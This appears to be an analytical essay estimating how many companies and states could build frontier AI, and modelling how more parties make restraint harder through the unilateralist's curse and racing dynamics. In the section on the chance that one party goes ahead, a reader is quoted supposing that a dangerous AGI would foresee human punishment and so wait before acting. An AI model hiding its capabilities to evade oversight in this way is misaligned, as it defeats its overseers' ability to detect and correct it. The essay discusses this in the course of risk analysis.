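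The gap in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The world had 3.4 months to prepare if the danger starts at 51, but the nine-point gap to Claude Fable 5 matters more if safety depends on defenders having the better model.

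The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between the United States and China looks much like the gap between closed and open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to beat that score, came out five months earlier. The gap was smaller in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 appeared only about five weeks after OpenAI's o1, the first American model to reach its level. Qian points out that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, although people in Washington keep describing China as catching up.

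All these lags are measured from public releases, but the leaders have better models in-house. Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 with a pretraining loss of 0.238, according to 机器之心. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, has a loss of 0.237 and came out on 9 November. Followers hold models back too, but their true lag behind the leaders' internal models is probably a couple of months longer than the table shows.

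### Comparing pretraining directly

An index like ECI reflects both pretraining and everything a developer does afterwards. Comparing losses would isolate pretraining, but companies test on different text and split it into tokens differently, so their losses usually can't be compared. Microsoft's can be compared with OpenAI's, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported the result in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. The other figures come from OpenAI and 机器之心.

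| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

Suleyman said MAI-2 Base was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. At the pace METR has measured since February 2026 (0.156 a year), OpenAI would take four to five months to go from Microsoft's score to GPT-6.2 Astra's, and nearly seven to reach the unreleased model's. This conversion is rough, but it gives about the same lag as the capability indexes.

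This comparison covers only base models and leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so a company that matches the leader's loss may still be ahead or well behind in finished products.

Anthropic's losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. They look much lower than OpenAI's only because Anthropic uses different data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's statement that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year until April 2026 and by about 0.043 a year after that. Its pace doubled while OpenAI's rose sevenfold, which fits the suspicion that much of OpenAI's jump came from clearing a backlog.

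Anthropic and OpenAI are close on capability. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, just under the 177.4 of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. The comparison favors Anthropic somewhat, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

### Five others within two years

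Nobody can directly test Yudkowsky's forecast of five others within two years, because it concerns the power to destroy the world, but it can be compared with how long five other organizations took to match a leading model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by March 2025 at least eight other organizations had matched it on Epoch AI's published scores.

| Organization | First model to match GPT-4 | Date | ECI (GPT-4: 126.0) | Training compute in FLOP (GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25) |
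|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 127.0 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.3 | not given |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.6 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.4 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
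| Microsoft | Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.2 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Alibaba was the fifth, after 18 months, so the forecast was about right or, if anything, too cautious. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, with an interval from 121.5 to 134.0. If the true score is at the top of that range, only about four organizations matched it in time.

Other organizations matched later leaders sooner. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024, and by September 2025 five other organizations had passed its score. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Alibaba and Moonshot became the fifth and sixth to pass it on the same day in April 2026. It now takes eight to ten months for five others to match the leader. Some of their scores differ from the leader's by only a fraction of a point, well within the margin of error, but the errors would have to be much larger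 to bring the time back up to two years.

Falling costs explain only part of how quickly followers catch up. At the usual rates, the cost of a fixed capability falls a little less than threefold in eight months, so a developer that catches up in that time must already have had a comparable budget or some other help. Meta, Mistral and xAI matched GPT-4 through spending, using at least as much compute as OpenAI had. DeepSeek matched it after 21 months with about a sixth of the compute, which is close to what we would expect if better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year.

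Some recent cases are harder to explain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release, with an estimated eleventh of the compute. If methods improve threefold a year, that would account for a factor of 1.7 and leave a factor of nearly seven unexplained. The compute estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch calls speculative, may be wrong, methods may be improving faster than threefold a year, or the followers may be learning from the leaders' models.

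### Ways around the training bill

Downloading a model is the quickest way to get its capabilities. By the formula above, a hobbyist with $10,000 would wait almost eight years to train a model as good as today's best, but Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU catch up with the frontier within about a year. How long the hobbyist waits therefore depends mostly on whether a developer near the frontier publishes its model's weights. Selling access through an API, where customers send questions to a model on the developer's own computers, also spreads the capability, but the developer can cut off a customer, while it can't recall published weights.

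Another shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released much smaller models, which were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained further on R1's answers. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a rival could do much the same with a closed model by paying for its answers, unless the provider notices. Several people told Qian that the United States needs stricter measures against this.

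Restraint by the leaders would also slow their followers, which Yudkowsky's short version leaves out. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so if the leaders never train a dangerous model, followers have no outputs to imitate and no weights to steal, and have to pay the full cost of developing the first one. Cheaper chips and published research would still help them, but they would probably get there later than the recent lags of a few months suggest.

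Theft gives the thief the finished model at once. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as parties that might try it. Anthropic evidently takes the risk seriously. It moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security around its weights. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify the original date. But it grants that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic also reported a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

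Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't learn from them how to build the next model, but people who worked on the model can teach that. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that after the leading companies stopped publishing, efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who switched companies. An engineer who changes jobs takes along years of knowledge about which experiments failed, and securing the weights doesn't prevent that.

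## How many teams could build a frontier system?

In mid-2026, the largest training run on public record was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, could repeat it in about nine days. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, as xAI became known after joining SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives its peak speed in August 2026 as 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second, in 8-bit arithmetic. If a run achieves 30% of that speed, it takes

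$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{0.3\times 2.2\times10^{21}} \approx 7.6\times10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 9\ \text{days}$$

Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large data center costs about $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, so nine days would cost its owner about $200 million. Many companies have that much, but the site itself cost $35.8 billion, and nine days on it would be of little use to a team that didn't know what to train.

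### The run and everything around it

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run by July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. A tenfold rise since early 2023 means the record roughly doubled each year. That is slower than the 3.5-fold yearly growth on Epoch AI's dashboard, and a little slower than the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured from 2016, which pointed to billion-dollar runs by 2027. Missing data may be one reason. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little information on closed models after early 2025, so companies may have done costlier runs that outsiders have not recorded.

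The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. At the same ratio, a developer whose final run cost $200 million would spend $2 billion on compute in total. A team that learned from the leader what works could avoid much of that spending.

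Data centers have grown faster than the recorded cost of training runs. The computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Builders began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. By October the equipment there was worth $9.1 billion, and Epoch AI expects the total to reach $58 billion in early 2027. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

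A developer can avoid the up-front cost by renting, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but renting is also expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

### What is getting scarcer

Established companies can still find capital. The largest cloud companies will invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and even that doesn't buy enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. They can borrow the difference, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of money is unlikely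 to stop frontier compute from growing in the near term. However, Anthropic could show its lenders extraordinary revenue growth, which a new laboratory can't do.

Experienced researchers have become more expensive. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so a team can't save much by waiting for cheaper chips alone. When Meta decided in 2025 that it had fallen behind, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages. He was paying in large part for unpublished know-how, since the results of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 are mostly in its employees' heads and internal documents.

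Electricity made up only 2–6% of those development costs. Getting enough of it in one place is harder, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. SpaceXAI got power for Colossus 2 sooner by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. Outside the United States and China, total generating capacity is the limit. An AI industry that needed 30 gigawatts would use about 25% of Japan's capacity, 50% of France's or 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Those countries could still host a few very large sites, and one is enough for a training run.

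High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside the processor, also rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. Training data seems less of a problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that public data won't limit the growth of training runs before 2030, partly because developers are getting better at training on AI-generated text.

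The leaders may also crowd others out of the chip market. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. Everyone else's share would fall from 80% to 20%, but the total would be 243 times as large, so they would have about 60 times as much compute as now. Tripling probably won't last that long, but the example shows how the leaders could dominate the market while more teams become able to do a 2026-sized run.

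### Forecasts of model counts

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed various levels of training compute. A model is notable if, for example, it is highly cited, widely used or the best of its kind. Epoch AI projected the largest run of each year from the price of the cluster, the computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010:

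$$\text{models above } T = M \times P\!\left(r > \frac{T}{C_{\max}}\right)$$

*M* is the number of notable models released in a year, *C*_max is the compute of the largest run, and *r* is a model's compute divided by *C*_max. Adding up the years gives the total. The median case continues past trends, and the other two are meant as plausible extremes.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
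| Price of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The total rises steeply because the threshold is fixed while the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and five years of such growth would bring the largest run to nearly 10^30 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP model would then need roughly a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute, and Epoch AI expects it to be about average for a notable model.

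Another 2025 forecast used the same database to model how future releases would be distributed over training compute, then counted those above each threshold. Its median was 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148. Epoch AI's median reaches 80 about a year earlier. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both extrapolate from the same historical models.

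The median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later. The recorded count so far is lower. Epoch AI's public list of large models, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only two have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Opus 4 might not belong there, since its plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25. Adding Grok 4 brings the count to three.

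An exact count for late 2026 would require figures that the companies keep private. OpenAI and Google haven't published the training compute of many of their models, some of which probably passed 10^26 FLOP. But a leading model doesn't need that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, based on comments from Anthropic that suggest it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The true number by December could be anywhere from the conservative 10 to the median 30.

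If it is well below 30, a lack of investment isn't the reason. Colossus 2 passed $30 billion in June 2026, which is what the largest cluster costs in 2030 in the conservative case. Companies may have spent more of the money on serving customers, running experiments and reinforcement learning than on larger pretraining runs. Three companies also share Colossus 2, so the whole site isn't available for one run.

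### Why a count of models is not a count of parties

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 organizations. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. A developer that releases several large models is still one party that would have to agree to restraint.

A count based on a compute threshold can also miss efficient developers and include some that used a lot of compute without coming near the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't appear on a list that starts at 10^25. The Saudi oil company Aramco does appear, because its Metabrain model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, though hardly anyone would name Aramco among the builders of AGI.

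Epoch AI's number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run is a better guide to the size of the leading group. It grows by only 11% a year in the median case, because this threshold rises together with the largest run. A developer that matches the largest run today and then stops scaling up would drop out of the group after 18 months:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4.6} \approx 1.5\ \text{years}$$

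So cheaper compute adds newcomers to this group only if their spending also grows about as fast as the leader's. Epoch AI warns that the historical trend is weak. A typical year had three such models, and Epoch's conservative case assumes three again in 2030. The median of 11 is also for models, and one company may well make several of them.

The teams near the frontier are the ones that might build the next dangerous system first. Counting only them understates how many teams could reach a fixed level of danger, because a company that stopped scaling in 2026 could still build a 2026-level model in 2030.

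### The American companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers combined at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
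| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest public models, and Meta and SpaceXAI are close behind. In July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceX released Grok 4.5, which were both competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some tests at a much lower price. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* says these releases suggest there may eventually be six or more frontier developers, rather than the two or three that investors had expected.

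A company that owns chips may not use them to compete at the frontier. SpaceXAI, for example, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. It could presumably take that capacity back for its own training when the contract allows, so it still counts as a team that could build a frontier system.

Microsoft belongs with Meta and SpaceXAI, since its MAI-2 Base came within months of OpenAI's best base models. Amazon is harder to place because, although it has the money and designs its own chips, Epoch AI knows little about how much compute Amazon gives to its own frontier research. Nvidia has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and can supply itself with its own products before it supplies customers.

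### China

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, and it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in November 2026, compared with 1.11 million at Colossus 2 in August. Epoch AI's November dashboard puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, which would lower the share to about 5%. To estimate Horinger's capacity, the researchers measured its cooling equipment in satellite images, derived the electric power from that, and estimated the chips from Huawei's sales.

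A larger site nearby, in Ulanqab, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance as the site's possible user. DeepSeek plans a site of about one gigawatt in the same area, which could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

China has the electricity but not enough advanced chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's, so a Chinese data center would have only 40% of the computing capacity of an American one with the same power supply. Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to close this decade. Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output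 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Estimates of China's total compute differ a lot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips bought, smuggled, made in China and rented abroad, and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on demand was nearly the same, though ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives 4.6 million for 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training.

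If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, China's 16-fold disadvantage in compute would by itself put it 21 months behind. The Institute for Progress puts the actual lag at about six and a half months and credits distillation from stronger models for much of the difference. Even the Horinger site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four months at 30% of the site's peak speed. The shortage therefore limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve, but several of them can still train a large model.

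The Chinese developers to count are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. These companies have far less income to reinvest than their American rivals. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### States and new laboratories

Governments have mostly helped companies build, and have done little publicly known frontier training themselves. China's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" program moves computing to western regions where electricity is cheap, and Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects under it. Huawei's Horinger site is part of the program, but Huawei owns the chips. Aramco's Metabrain is the closest thing to a state project on Epoch AI's list, because the Saudi state controls the company.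 A government could also take over a private developer's work, which would change who makes the decisions without adding a team.

Well-known researchers have raised very large sums for laboratories with little or nothing to sell. The amounts below come from company announcements and press reports at the time.

| Laboratory | Founders | Amount raised | What it had built or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
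| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and others | $2 billion, April 2025, after $1 billion in 2024 | no product when it raised the money |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati (OpenAI) and others | $2 billion, July 2025 | Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, launched in October 2025 |
| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus (OpenAI) and Ekin Dogus Cubuk (Google DeepMind) | $300 million, September 2025 | planned automated laboratories for materials science |
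| Humans& | researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google, among others | $480 million, January 2026 | planned AI that helps people work together |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta) and others | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | planned "world models" that learn how physical environments behave |

A $2 billion first round is huge, but Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than three weeks. It would just about cover the research compute that a $200 million training run implies, with nothing left for salaries. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab could probably afford one serious attempt at a model like those of 2025, if their researchers remember enough to avoid most of the failed experiments. The other three have less money and have chosen different goals. If one of their ideas turned out to need much less compute than current methods, the group behind it would matter far more than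 you would expect from its budget.

### A rough number

Suppose a party is capable if it could build, within about a year, a model as good as the best public ones of December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already qualify. Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft very likely do, and the five Chinese developers probably do, judging by their recent record, which makes 11. Amazon, Nvidia, Huawei, Mistral and two or three of the new laboratories could plausibly qualify too, for a total of about 18.

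The low estimate is about six teams. The number depends more on how much the followers rely on the leaders' models than on any other assumption. If the Chinese developers keep up mainly by training on the answers of American models, they might be unable to build a system that no American company had built first, which would leave only the six large American companies. If they could build one with their own research and copy only to save time, the number is 11 or more. The short lags measured so far are consistent with both possibilities, because the followers have always had a stronger model to learn from.

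## Why does each extra party make restraint harder?

Suppose *n* parties could each build a dangerous system, and each has the same chance *p* of going ahead, whatever the others do. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table includes a row for 11 parties, a middling estimate of how many teams could match the best public models of December 2026.

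| Parties | Total risk if *p* is 1% | Total risk if *p* is 5% | Highest *p* that keeps total risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 2.1% |
| 11 | 10% | 43% | 0.95% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 0.53% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 0.21% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 0.11% |

To keep the total risk at 10%, each party's failure rate can be about 2% if there are five parties, but only about 0.2% if there are 50. The lower rate would be hard for companies and governments to achieve because they change leaders every few years.

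If *p* is each party's chance of breaking restraint in a given year, the chance that at least one does so depends on the number of parties multiplied by the number of years they must hold back. For 11 parties with a 1% chance each per year, that combined chance is 67% after ten years. If cheaper compute raised the number of parties steadily from 11 to 50 over that decade, it would be about 95%.

The number of parties matters most when *p*, each party's chance of going ahead, is neither large nor tiny. If *p* is 50%, the chance that at least one party goes ahead is 75% with only two parties, and the number of further parties matters little. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is only about 0.01% even with 100 parties.

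### How likely is one party to go ahead?

Readers of Bergal's post argued about *p*. One found an average of about 0.01 plausible, which would mean that nobody builds unsafe AGI until about 100 parties can. By the formula, the chance that someone builds it reaches 50% at 69 parties. The reader thought laws or a widely shared understanding of the danger could keep *p* that low, and that this understanding might come from research, ordinary human caution or "warning shots" (accidents bad enough to frighten people).

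Another reader doubted that argument alone could have so large an effect. This reader thought a warning shot might help but didn't expect one severe enough, because an AGI able to do serious damage could also guess that humans would punish it, and so would wait. This fits the objection that one of the first few capable parties will probably go ahead, which would put *p* far above 1%.

A third reader offered limited evidence, having met two people who considered building AGI an important goal. One thought it morally good to increase complexity in the universe, and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies to build this thing". We can't infer from two people who want to build AGI how a typical company or government would behave. But the parties able to build it aren't typical either, because most of them got there by trying. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*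 (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) mentions a similar effect, in which people who judge a project harmful may stop developing the ability to carry it out, so those who still have the ability tend to favor the project.

Cheaper compute might therefore lower the average *p*, since the parties able to build AGI would then include universities and ordinary companies that never set out to do so. But in this formula an additional party can't reduce the total risk, although a very cautious one adds very little to it.

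### When choices move together

The formula assumes that the parties decide independently, but they don't. They read the same research, and several of them answer to the same government. Suppose that in nine possible futures out of ten, everyone sees the danger clearly and nobody builds. In the tenth, the danger looks small and each party has a 10% chance of going ahead. The average *p* is still 1%, but the total risk is now 4% for five parties, 9% for 20 and 10% for 100. It can't exceed 10%, however many parties there are, because nobody builds in the other nine futures.

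Parties also react to one another. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. A promise to stop if everyone else does is harder to act on in a large group. A party that is 95% sure each rival will hold back, and treats their choices as independent, can be 81% sure that all four rivals will in a group of five, but only 38% sure that all 19 will in a group of 20. So *p* itself probably rises with *n*.

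The physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and he guessed correctly that scientists elsewhere were finding the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he first vowed to tell no one. But when war broke out, he feared a German bomb and spoke to colleagues, which set off the British project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

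### Well-meaning parties with bad estimates

Rotblat wanted to do good, and Bostrom and colleagues show that good intentions don't remove the problem of numbers. Suppose that every party would act only if doing so helped the world, but that nobody knows the true value *V* of acting. Each party makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error. If *V* is negative, a party wrongly goes ahead when its error is large enough to make the estimate positive. The probability of that is

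$$p = 1-F(-V)$$

where *F* gives the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount. A single party that goes ahead is enough, so the most optimistic estimate in the group decides what happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the goods are worth.

In the main example, the true value *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single party makes the mistake 16% of the time. The table also includes other true values.

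| True value, in standard deviations of the error | 1 party | 5 parties | 20 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

Large groups do most of their damage when the decision is a close call. AGI can be a close call even if it could kill everyone, because the table measures the harm relative to the errors in people's estimates, and those errors are enormous too. Informed people's expectations for AGI range from the end of most diseases to the end of humanity.

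The parties can protect themselves by demanding more evidence as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero a party's estimate should be before it acts. If the errors and the true values the parties initially expect both have a standard deviation of 1, this threshold is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. When *V* is −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four parties acts by mistake from about 50% to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, correctly argues that the curse doesn't apply to everyone regardless of how they reason. But a party needs some idea of how many others there are, and it has to trust them to be equally careful. Both are harder when some of the others are unknown.

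Another remedy is to let the group decide. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced safety guidelines. Many laboratories took part, so having many parties doesn't by itself rule out restraint. But the pause lasted only months and ended with permission to continue, which made it much easier to accept than an open-ended ban.

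National laws can also help, but the problem reappears between countries, because the country with the most favorable opinion of a technology is the most likely to allow it.

A government can also underestimate the value of a treaty, and if the treaty needs every signature, that one government can block it. Each additional party therefore makes a mistaken launch more likely and a unanimous agreement against launching less likely.

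Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the US government's pessimism about the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to colleagues with access to the same information. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have had too much deference. The objection seems weak for AGI, because nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

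### A race with more runners

Competing parties have a reason to go ahead even when they judge the danger correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

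A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is the point where no team gains by changing its own level of safety. Take teams that don't know how able anyone is, including themselves. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

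$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as that is below 1. If it isn't, every team takes full precautions. An extra rival doesn't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but it makes it less likely that this team's AI will be the one that matters. So each team cares less about how safe its own AI would be.

In the model's other two cases, teams know either only their own ability or everyone's. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two settings. In the first, skill matters little and rivals hate to lose (*μ* = 1, *e* = 1), while in the second, skill matters a lot and rivals mind losing less (*μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5).

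| Setting | What teams know | Disaster risk with 2 teams | 5 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little skill, high enmity | nothing | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Little skill, high enmity | their own ability | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Little skill, high enmity | everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Much skill, lower enmity | nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Much skill, lower enmity | their own ability | 3.0% | 1.3% | 55% |
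| Much skill, lower enmity | everyone's ability | 9.7% | 22% | 58% |

Extra teams lower the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own ability. Going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner among five is less likely to be weak. But the risk is lowest at four teams, exceeds 17% at ten and reaches 55% at 20.

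Frontier developers publish benchmark scores and can test one another's products, so they are probably closest to the model's case in which teams know everyone's ability and each added team raises the risk. Their knowledge is incomplete, though, because some internal systems are secret. The model also leaves out many things, including the possibility that a team changes its mind when it sees what a rival has done.

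Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies speed instead of precautions. The labs in this model choose how much of their compute to put into making AI more capable, and a slower pace leaves more time for safety research. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

$$N r+\kappa (N-1)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}$$

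*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize *Π*, and *B* is what each lab keeps whoever wins. The first term grows with *N* because a lab counts only its own share of the hazard but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner. The second term also grows with *N* because there are more rivals to take the prize from. Under a rule that binds every lab equally, no lab can get ahead, so the hurdle is just *r*.

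| | Hazard a month of delay must save | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

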